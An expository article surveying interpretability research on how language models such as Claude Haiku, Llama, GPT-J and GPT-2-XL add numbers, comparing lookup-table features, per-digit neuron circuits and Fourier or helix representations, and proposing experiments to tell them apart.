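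The conclusion is true only if "algorithm" means something narrower. Nikankin and colleagues compare the models with children who learn column addition, a method that repeats a few exact steps in every column and works for numbers of any length. Requiring it to work for any length is too strict for a model that reads and writes a whole number as one token, because even a circuit that carried perfectly would have no single token for a number above 999.

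Mistakes are not decisive either, since a person who follows the school method also makes them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested became unreliable as the numbers got longer. Most of their errors came from shifting one number out of line or from borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The borderline errors largely fit a simple model in which each such carry goes wrong independently with probability p, so that

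P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

for a sum with n of them. If p is 1%, a sum with 50 borderline carries comes out right about 61% of the time. A correct procedure with one unreliable step would fail in the same way.

Nothing in the neuron types suggests that Llama repeats one small set of steps for each column, so Nikankin and colleagues are right that it doesn't add as schoolchildren do. But their conclusion doesn't mean that the model lacks a systematic method. Haiku gets every two-digit sum right, and its graph has a definite order, from operands to lookup tables to sums.

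### One circuit per digit

Baeumel and colleagues, in *Modular Arithmetic*, see more structure in the same kind of neurons. They propose that a model solves 347+231 with three groups of neurons working in parallel: one for 7+1, one for 4+3 and one for 3+2. They tested this on Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, and Gemma 2 9B.

They selected the neurons with a Fisher score, which measures how well a neuron's activity distinguishes different digit pairs. For the units position, the prompt 347+231 belongs to the class "7 and 1", together with 217+651 and every other sum whose numbers end in 7 and 1. The score is

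F = Σ n_c (m_c − m)² / Σ n_c v_c

where the sums run over the classes c, n_c is the number of prompts in a class, m_c and v_c are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on them, and m is its mean over all prompts. As a made-up example, take two classes of equal size in which a neuron's mean activity is 3 and 1. If the variance within each class is 0.5, the score is 2, but if it is 5, the score is only 0.2. With the 1,000 prompts that the researchers used for each operation, a neuron that ignored the units digits would score about 0.06 by chance. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the best one for each circuit, which probably flatters the results a little.

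The main experiment copies neuron activity from one sum into another. Normally, Llama answers 347+231 with 578 and 261+512 with 773. When the researchers run the first sum but set the neurons for the units digit to the activity they had on the second, Llama answers 573, with the 5 and 7 from the first sum and the 3 from the second.

The swap often worked, but not reliably. The table shows how often it changed exactly the intended digit in 200 pairs of additions that shared their first number.

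| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Of Llama's three digit circuits, the tens circuit has the least convincing evidence, and the tens digit is also the one that a rough size estimate would have to supply. Swapping neurons also affected more than the digit it targeted. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the answer with both its tens and units digits from the other sum gained 11. The researchers tracked all eight ways to combine the digits of the two answers, and together these lost 30 points, which must have gone to other outputs. If many of those outputs were near misses, they would suggest a size estimate.

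The circuits are also very large, taking up about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives an even smaller figure for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. With all but 28 of that layer's neurons set to zero, the model still got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% when intact. A high Fisher score shows that a neuron responds to a digit, but the neuron may have little effect on the answer.

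In Gemma, which writes one digit at a time, the hundreds circuit covered 70% to 90% of the neurons per layer when the model was about to write the first digit. A tens circuit appeared in only a few layers, perhaps to check for a carry, and there was no units circuit.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be parts of their digit circuits. In a small check of the highest-scoring neurons, they found one for even totals in the units circuit and one for totals from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. This makes the two neuron accounts compatible. The digit-circuit account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, which has a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a tens circuit.

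### What happens when there is a carry

The main data used to select and test neurons contains no sums with carries. This keeps the digits independent, but it also removes the sums on which the two accounts differ most. Without carries, a neuron for totals from 500 to 599 responds to the same sums as a neuron for hundreds digits that add up to 5. Selecting neurons from this data also can't reveal a carry neuron, because the carry is 0 in every prompt.

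In a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues again started from 347+231=578 and replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity from 347+415=762, where 7+5=12 produces a carry. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit also supplies the carry, and 572 if it supplies only the digit. Over 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it. A similar test on the tens circuit gave the same result, and they infer that the model handles carries elsewhere.

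The result fits poorly with the two-pathway account, at least as a description of Llama. If the swap left an estimate near 578 intact, the model should choose the nearest number ending in 2, which is 582. For some other pairs, the answer without the carry is nearer. Across all units digits for pairs that share one number, the answer with the carry and the answer without it are each nearer in 42% of cases, and the remaining 15% are ties. A model that chose the nearest number should have favoured the two kinds of answer about equally. The result is fairly good evidence that Llama sets its tens digit in some other way, although such a large swap could have disturbed the estimate.

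Other evidence suggests that digits and carries are less separate. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's final-layer activity for a given output digit splits further by the incoming carry.

### Numbers stored as digits

A digit circuit can work only if the model represents a number's digits separately, which it may not do when 347 is a single token. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read numbers up to 2,000 from the activity of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes represented each digit as a point on a circle. They recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, which splits numbers into digits. Probes for most other bases scored below 20%, with base 5 the main exception at about 70%. Probes that predicted the whole number directly were right less than 1% of the time.

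The last result doesn't rule out a size estimate. Levy and Geva cite earlier work in which probes' predictions of a number's value correlated well with the true value but were rarely exact. A rough estimate would produce that pattern. Haiku also represents both the last digit and the approximate size of each operand, such as _6 and ~30 for 36.

Llama's errors are more informative. On sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, and on sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. The two-pathway account fits 823 well, because the last digit is right and the size is slightly off, but it doesn't fit 633, because a faulty estimate would be unlikely to miss by exactly 200. That error looks much more like a mistake in a hundreds digit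 computed separately.

Levy and Geva also flipped one digit's position on the circle, to try to change the digit by 5, before the model completed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". The answer changed exactly as intended in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half of the answers came close. The digit representation therefore has some effect on the answer, but they say the model may also store the number in other ways.

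### How far single neurons can be trusted

All of these results assume that a neuron has a role people can identify. Two studies from November 2026 make that assumption more plausible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) interprets neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, Goodfire) similarly describes neurons as sparse, predictable units that usually have short descriptions.

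Shone and Dunlap's experiments concern facts rather than sums, but their point about outputs also matters for arithmetic. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributes almost exclusively when the total ends in 7. But its automatically generated description, based on the text that activates it, mentions years, US presidents and historical timelines.

Results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to much larger ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

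*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For addition, the obvious two explanations to test against each other are many rules of thumb and one circuit per digit.

### A tens circuit or a rough estimate?

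Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that track the tens digit or the last digit of the answer to a two-digit sum. They scored each neuron by the chance that it contributes more to a random sum with a given property than to one without it, so 0.5 means no relation. For every possible last digit, they found a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and the best one for totals ending in 1 scored 0.999. Many neurons also scored well for tens digits, but their plots were blurrier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may approximate the overall sum instead of computing the tens digit.

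The interventions on Haiku don't settle the question, because 95 is in the middle of the nineties. The wrong answers 98 and 91 have both the right tens digit and roughly the right size, and the spread of about five numbers after the loss of _6 + _9 would also fit within the nineties.

A sum at or near a multiple of ten would be more informative. For 36+54=90, researchers could suppress the lookup-table features for _6 + _4. If the model estimates the size of the sum, its answers should then spread over roughly 88 to 92. If it has a separate circuit for the tens digit, they should stay between 90 and 99, or between 80 and 89 if the model also lost the carry.

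To distinguish the two accounts in Llama, the swap experiment needs pairs whose last digits are more than 5 apart. Suppose the researchers copy the units activity from 120+230=350 into 349+230=579. Separate digit circuits would give 570, while a model that kept its size estimate and output the nearest number ending in 0 would give 580. The published example can't distinguish the accounts, because 573 and 583 are equally far from 578. If all digits that meet the researchers' conditions are equally likely, both accounts predict the same answer for about 79% of the pairs, and another 9% are ties. The predictions differ for the remaining 12%, or about 24 of the 200 pairs in each set, which could already provide a first test.

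## Lookup tables or rotations on circles

The accounts so far break addition into many small conditions, such as "ends in 6" or "near 57". Other research starts from how a model stores numbers. Levy and Geva's probes treated each digit as a point on a circle. If a model does store numbers on circles, it could add them by adding angles, without a lookup table.

### Numbers as angles

On a circle of period T, the number n sits at the angle

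θ = 360° × n / T

and its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ. Researchers call such a pair of coordinates a Fourier feature, because Fourier analysis describes functions as sums of waves like these. On the period-10 circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, and ten steps lead back to the start. The numbers 6, 36 and 86 therefore share one position, and the circle records only the last digit.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The total is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. The full turn corresponds to the 10 in 6+9=15, and it drops out without a separate step. A circle with a different period gives the remainder when the same sum is divided by that period.

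| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The period-100 circle gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. An error of 10° there changes the answer by almost 3, while the same error on the period-10 circle is less than a third of a step. The long period therefore gives the rough position, and the short periods add precision. None of the four circles can distinguish 95 from 195, so the model also needs a linear component, a direction along which larger numbers lie further out.

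To pick an answer, a model can give each candidate c a score that compares its angles with those of the sum s:

score(c) = Σ cos(360° × (s − c) / T)

where the sum runs over the four periods. With these equal weights, which are only an illustration, 95 scores 4 and 94 scores about 1.1, but 85 and 105 both score 3.8. A slightly noisy model of this kind should therefore usually miss by exactly 10.

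Adding angles is harder than it sounds for a transformer, because the model works with coordinates. The rule for combining them is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Simply adding the two lists of coordinates does not do this. A rotation therefore needs an intermediate, nonlinear step that combines the operands, just as a lookup table does.

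### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues described a similar split between the size of a sum and its remainders in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), nine months before Anthropic's papers. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in five ways. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

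For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", they converted the output of each layer into scores for the possible answers. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that share a remainder with 108, such as even numbers (the MLP in layer 33) or numbers ending in 8 (the MLP in layer 45). Consistent with this, predictions read out between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

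The scores across all possible answers form a wavy curve, which Fourier analysis splits into waves of different periods. Waves with periods of about 10 or less carry information about remainders, and longer ones about size. Zhou and colleagues built filters that removed one kind or the other from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

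| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-2-XL's errors are more informative than its accuracy because they show both expected kinds of failure. Without long-period components in its MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short-period components in its attention layers, it was off by less than 6. The published answers from the Haiku experiments, 98 and 91, show only the case where the last digit is wrong.

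Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size and attention layers mainly handle remainders. The evidence for the claim about size is strong, since removing long periods from attention hardly mattered. The claim about remainders is less clear. Removing short periods from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs also contribute to the last digit. The filters also act on a layer's output, which may contain results computed in earlier layers. For example, a late attention layer could pass on a remainder that an earlier MLP had computed.

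This split seems to depend on what the model learned from ordinary text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, but it showed no short-period waves and often missed by 1. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached only 54%. It reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers copied its number embeddings from the pretrained model and held them fixed.

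Zhou and colleagues also tested models without further training, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. Of the wrong answers, 93% for GPT-J and 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2 were off by a multiple of 10. So were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not inspect. This fits the wave account but only weakly supports it, because a model with a separate circuit for the tens digit would make the same kind of error.

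### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed an algorithm. They tested GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%) on the same 10,000 sums that Anthropic used. They studied GPT-J, whose ungated neurons are easier to interpret, in the most detail.

They modelled a number a in the residual stream as

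h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the angles are in radians and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. With one circle and a linear component, the numbers would lie on a helix, like the thread of a screw. With four circles the shape is harder to picture, but Kantamneni and Tegmark still call it a helix. It has nine terms, while GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

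To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the new sum. They replaced the activity at that number with the activity from the original sum and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They then repeated the experiment using only a fitted approximation of the original activity. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

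| What replaces the activity | Rise in the right answer's logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The complete original activity | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the linear component | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix thus preserves most of the information GPT-J uses about the number, and the circles account for nearly all of that. Overfitting is unlikely, because a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the nine best general-purpose directions on the remaining 20%, and one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from the activity hurt performance about as much as removing all the activity at that position. The helix fit less well for some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, where the general-purpose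 directions did better.

The proposed algorithm, called the Clock, is named after the turning of a clock hand. Earlier researchers had described it in tiny transformers trained on modular addition. In GPT-J it has four stages:

1. The model places each operand on its own helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a+b.
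4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads reproduce about 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the twenty mainly move the operands, five write the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. The five that write the sum take their input from earlier MLPs, which supports the suspicion that late attention layers in GPT-2-XL pass on remainders without computing them.

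About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input of each of these neurons with waves in a, b and a+b, then replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones. This kept roughly 75% of the performance.

The third stage, where the addition happens, has the weakest support. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the cosine rule given above, but they could not isolate that computation. They show a helix for each operand before these layers and a helix for the sum afterwards. Any method of producing the sum's helix from the operands' helices would fit this evidence, including a lookup table. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama is by far the best at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated neurons allow other methods.

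GPT-J's mistakes also give evidence about the carry. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Failing to carry would explain only the low answers, and those should then come mostly from sums that need a carry, but a statistical test found no such link. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the errors more likely arise when the model reads the answer off the helix, where numbers 10 apart look alike on three of the four circles.

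They attribute the use of circles to noise in the straight-line representation of numbers. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997). Yet adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for totals up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### A spike is not yet a usable circle

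Part of the evidence for Fourier features comes from spectra. Researchers list a model's embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, apply a Fourier transform, and find spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spikes can depend on exactly how many numbers are included. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the spike at period 2 when they used 360 numbers but not when they used 361.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a deeper problem in *Convergent Evolution*, which shares four of its five authors with the GPT-2-XL study. They found the same spikes in every system they examined, including old-fashioned word embeddings and a count of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For last digits, a transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance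 after training on the same text, even though its spike at period 10 was larger.

For example, suppose a model stores each number from 0 to 99 only as the sum of its digits. This sum rises with the last digit and falls back every ten numbers, which produces a spike at period 10. But 9, 27 and 36 all have the sum 9, so the sum doesn't determine the last digit.

Fu and colleagues say that earlier studies, including their own, were wrong to infer usable remainders from spikes alone. This correction does little to weaken the main results on addition, because those also rest on filters and replacements that changed the models' answers. Fu and colleagues also found that remainders could be read almost perfectly from language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. So Haiku very probably represents the last digits of numbers in a form that later layers can use.

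However, a model can learn to add without circles. In models that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, circles appeared reliably when each number spanned several tokens. When each number was one token, as in 36+59 for Haiku, several strategies worked, and the training algorithm affected which one the model learned.

### Anthropic's two positions

Ameisen and colleagues discussed the helix in their original paper and saw no great conflict, writing that their features show "essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method". In these terms, a feature for _6 marks one position on the period-10 circle, while ~30 marks a stretch of the line or of the period-100 circle. They also noted that some important features have operand plots similar to those of GPT-J's neurons.

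Ameisen and colleagues found one mismatch with the helix, in some of Haiku's features that respond to numbers starting with certain digits, such as 9_ or 95_. Such numbers neither repeat at a fixed interval nor form one range, so a few waves and a line can't describe the condition. They take this as a sign that the helix leaves something out, which is consistent with its failure to preserve 14% of the effect in GPT-J. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones may be artefacts.

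Several of the same researchers, including Lindsey and Ameisen, were more critical in August 2025, when they reviewed the method with co-authors from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. They reported that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, and used addition as their example. Evidence from other models points to a helix and trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task contain lookup-table features instead.

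The review also calls attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. An execution trace records every step a program takes on one input, such as a sorting program on one list, and the general rule has to be worked out from many traces. Similarly, an attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds two numbers in general.

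This second criticism applies less to addition than to most of Anthropic's examples, because the operand plots and the virtual weights together come close to a general description for numbers below 100. But that description isn't compressed. A table of last digits has 100 separate entries and doesn't show that raising either number by 1 raises the result by 1, whereas a description in terms of rotations on a circle includes that rule.

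### Does the method produce the table?

The review states the "shatter" criticism in a few sentences. Spelled out, it is an argument with four steps:

1. The model stores the operands and their sum on circles and a line.
2. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP outputs with few active features, and does not reward it for preserving geometry.
3. The cheapest way to do this is to cut the circles into short arcs and give each combination of arcs its own feature.
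4. A transcoder would therefore contain features such as _6 + _9 whether or not the model uses a table.

If all four hold, finding such features is no evidence that Haiku has memorised the one-digit addition table.

The idea that Haiku stores numbers on circles is still an inference, because the published helix fits are for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. The inference is safe for last digits, because Fu and colleagues found readable remainders so widely. The description of the training is correct.

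There is good evidence that sparse features divide curves into pieces. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and ten features cover it in overlapping stretches, with two or three active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related kind of trained substitute, in which many local, partly redundant features cover a curved structure and no single feature reveals its shape.

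Those examples concern how a model stores something. A transcoder also imitates what a model does, and it can make a worse error there by using a method the model doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a tiny network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. They normally found the right method, with one feature for positive values of each number and one for negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list that began with three 1s. The transcoder added a feature for that exact list, even though the network had no such unit, because training penalizes one active feature less than three.

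A _6 + _9 feature could arise in the same way, with one feature replacing several broad ones. The toy example shows that this is possible, not that it happened in Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders may also distort the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that these transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. If this happened in Haiku's addition, the real computation would have more steps than the graph shows. This error is different from showing a lookup table that the model doesn't use.

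The last step of the argument is too strong. Whether Haiku uses a table or the cosine rule, it has to combine the two operands nonlinearly to get their sum, so some units must respond to both numbers jointly. But the transcoder might make these units look more selective than they are. Each real unit could respond to a broad range of pairs, such as digits around 6 together with digits around 9, with several units active on every sum.

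The interventions on Haiku don't rule this out. Suppressing the _6 + _9 features subtracts their usual contribution from the MLP outputs, and that contribution promotes numbers ending in 5. Subtracting it should make the last digit less certain even if a dozen broad units had produced it together. The experiment confirms that the contribution matters, but not that one cell of a table produced it.

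### One unit, two descriptions

A lookup-table feature and a wave are less different than they seem. Take a unit that reads the period-10 circles of both operands and adds up

cos(36° × (a − 6)) + cos(36° × (b − 9))

For 36+59 both terms are 1, so the total is 2. If one last digit is off by 1, the total falls to 1.81, and any other change to the last digits lowers it further. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit is active only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, so it is a perfect _6 + _9 feature for that order of the operands. With a threshold of 1.7, it is also active for the four neighbouring cases. The threshold alone determines whether the formula gives a sharp table entry or a broad periodic neuron.

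The output side works the same way. If each of the 100 possible units writes an arrow that points to its own result on the period-10 circle, the _6 + _9 unit writes an arrow at 180°, the position of 5. Someone who measured only the layer's inputs and outputs would find two circles before it and the right circle after it, as they would if the layer used the Clock, even though the layer itself would be a lookup table.

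Llama 3.1 8B uses something close to this mixture. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes 28 addition neurons, each of which responds to remainders of the operands and writes in a fixed direction on a circle of matching period. One neuron, for example, responds to a clock time that is a multiple of 5 combined with a number of hours that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, much like an entry in a lookup table. But no single neuron gives the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of all the neurons of one period add up to an arrow that points to 22. Individual neurons follow this pattern less cleanly on ordinary written sums, because each of a neuron's two inputs responds to both operands.

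Olah distinguishes two easily confused complaints about transcoders. One is that they get the mechanism wrong. The other is that they describe the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by replacing a curve with many separate points, which takes more effort to work with but isn't misleading.

Haiku's character counting is the best example of the second kind. Gurnee and colleagues described it first with features and an attribution graph, then with curves, and found that the two descriptions matched. To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. Described with features, the same operation is a long list of weights between pairs of features, an extra burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They also report that their attempts to find the geometry without the features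 failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

So Haiku performs rotations, at least when it counts characters, and its features describe them accurately but clumsily. By analogy, the table and the circles in addition are probably two descriptions of largely the same computation. The analogy is imperfect because the researchers examined both descriptions of counting in one model, whereas for addition the features come from Haiku and the helix comes from other models.

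### What would decide it

If the lookup-table and rotation descriptions are equivalent, they should predict the same result for every change to the model, whereas some experiment should distinguish them if they describe two different mechanisms.

One possible test is to remove small parts of Haiku and see which sums are affected. If Haiku uses a lookup table, the entries are independent of each other, so removing some small part should spoil sums with a 6 and a 9 and leave the rest alone. If it uses rotations, the units that jointly perform them are shared among all the digits, so removing a few should make many different sums less precise. The test has to remove Haiku's own neurons, because removing a transcoder feature only subtracts what that feature was trained to produce.

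To better distinguish a lookup table from rotation, researchers could train a small model from scratch on sums that never add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but often combine both digits with others. A model that learns a table would have no entry for the missing pair and should fail on it, while one that learns to rotate should get it right. Zhou and colleagues' unseen sums don't test this, because their training set, a random 80% of all pairs up to 260, includes every combination of last digits many times. The experiment's result would apply only to the small model, though, and Haiku might have learned to add differently.

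Researchers could check whether Haiku's _6 + _9 feature depends on the transcoder by training a second one from a different starting point and looking for a match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports this kind of test for general features in open models. In one test, about 9,800 of a transcoder's 32,000 features had a close match in the second transcoder, and about 7,600 of those also matched a single neuron. In a transcoder with a million features, only about half of the recurring features matched a neuron, so a feature can recur without being a copy of a neuron.

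The same study compared how MLPs and transcoders respond to very small changes in their input, and found that the transcoders agreed with the MLPs mainly through the features that matched neurons. Olah had suggested training transcoders to match the original network's responses to such changes. Doing so removed the invented feature in the toy example. For addition, researchers could make the same comparison by shifting Haiku's representation of 36 slightly towards 37. A sharp _6 + _9 unit and a set of broad ones can give the same output for 36+59 but respond differently to this shift. Comparing their responses with those of Haiku's own MLP layers would show which is more accurate.

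## The same features at work outside written sums

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that spell out a sum, but ordinary text often requires addition without stating it. Lindsey and colleagues looked through passages that activate Haiku's _6 + _9 feature and found many without a written sum. In these passages, there was often still a reason to expect a number ending in 5, because predicting it required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

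### The year in a citation

One of these passages, about ways of making polymer materials, cites an article in the journal *Polymer* by volume (36), page (837) and year (1995). Haiku writes the year as two tokens, "1" and "995", and the _6 + _9 feature is active just before "995".

If a journal publishes one volume a year, the year follows from the volume number:

year = (founding year − 1) + volume number

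*Polymer* dates from 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last digits in this sum are the 9 of 1959 and the 6 of the volume number. The year 1959 isn't in the passage, so the model has to have learned when the journal began.

In the complete passage, the model could also take the easier route of copying the year 1995 from an earlier citation. The attribution graph uses only the short prompt "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", which leaves that citation out.

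The graph for this prompt contains five kinds of feature that also appear in written sums: add _6, add ~36, _6 + _9, ~36 + ~60 and sum = _95. Two groups of journal features take the place of the second number. One responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0. The paths then pass through features that promote numbers starting with 99 and end at the answer, 995.

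The founding year ends in 0, but the lookup-table feature _6 + _9 needs a 9, and no box in the diagram subtracts the 1. The model has probably learned a connection through which "founded in a year ending in 0" directly contributes the input that would normally come from a 9. The size path needs no such correction because 59 and 60 are nearly equal.

### Changing 1995 to 1998

To test the feature's role, Lindsey and colleagues first set Haiku's _6 + _9 features to −2 times their normal activity. In a second experiment, they set these features to −1 times their normal activity and switched on the _9 + _9 features.

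| Intervention | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%), 994 (0.4%) |
| Suppress _6 + _9 | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| Replace _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

Suppressing the _6 + _9 features had only a weak direct effect on the answer, but it reduced the "sum = _95" features and those that promote 995 to zero, which changed the answer. Indirect effects like this are more informative than direct ones because the method doesn't guarantee them.

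After the suppression, the six most likely completions were all between 992 and 999, so they were still in the right decade. But this is a weak test of the size estimate, because the features for numbers starting with 99 kept their normal strength and the "1" already in the prompt ruled out any year from 2000 on.

The replacement experiment allows a more precise prediction, because the addition table fixes the expected digit in advance. Since 9+9=18, the year should end in 8, and Haiku's most likely answer became 1998. On 36+59, by contrast, Ameisen and colleagues explained the answer 98 only after seeing it, and the same reasoning failed for 91. The replacement result still comes from only one prompt, and 1995 kept 18% of the probability.

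Haiku might also have memorised that volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since citations are common in training data. These experiments don't rule out a memorised link alongside the addition, because interventions this strong could override it. A better test would use a volume that no text in the training data cites, since the model could get its year right only by working it out.

### A table of times and a column of costs

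Another passage is a badly scanned old table of astronomical measurements, with letters in place of many digits. Each row gives the start and end of a period in hours and minutes. The last period starts at 6.45 minutes past the hour, and the _6 + _9 feature is most active where the model has to predict the period's end minute. The two preceding periods lasted 38.6 and 38.7 minutes, so a good guess is 6 + 39 = 45, which is correct. The table doesn't list the durations, so the model has to infer the 39 from earlier rows.

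The feature is also active in a table of business costs, where the cost rises from $26,880 in one month to $35,820 in the next. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a step of $8,970, but the printed figures differ by $8,940. The feature's role is probably the same either way, because it seems to concern the thousands, where 26 plus about 9 gives 35.

For these two tables, the researchers report only that the feature was active. They don't report interventions, so of the three examples, only the citation has evidence that the feature affects the answer.

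### How does the model know that it should add?

Before these features can help, the model has to recognise that the next number is a sum and find the two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Haiku does this and left it for future work.

The citation contains two numbers before the year, the volume number 36 and the page number 837, and the model uses only the volume number. An attribution graph can't explain why, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

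*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) gives a partial answer for another model, Llama-3 8B. The researchers studied how it solves word problems without chain of thought (CoT), meaning without writing out any steps. They copied activity between problems that differed in their numbers or in the required operation, and found three stages at the last token. The model represents the required operation around layers 13 and 14, attention brings in the numbers around layers 15 and 16, and the calculation starts at layer 18.

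This shows the order of events and that choosing the operation is separate from carrying it out. It doesn't explain how the model extracts "add these two numbers" from a story, and a journal citation resembles a schoolbook problem less than any of these stories does.

### When the sum is not the answer

In a longer calculation, the model has to use the result of an addition without outputting it. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27. In programming languages such as Python, "assert" checks that a statement is true.

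A lookup-table feature for 4 + 5 is active on this prompt and has two opposing effects. It directly promotes the answer 9, which would be right for a plain sum but is wrong here. It also activates features for a computed 9, which feed a lookup-table feature for 3 × 9 that promotes 27. Two other routes also support 27, one through "multiply by 3" and one through "say a multiple of 9".

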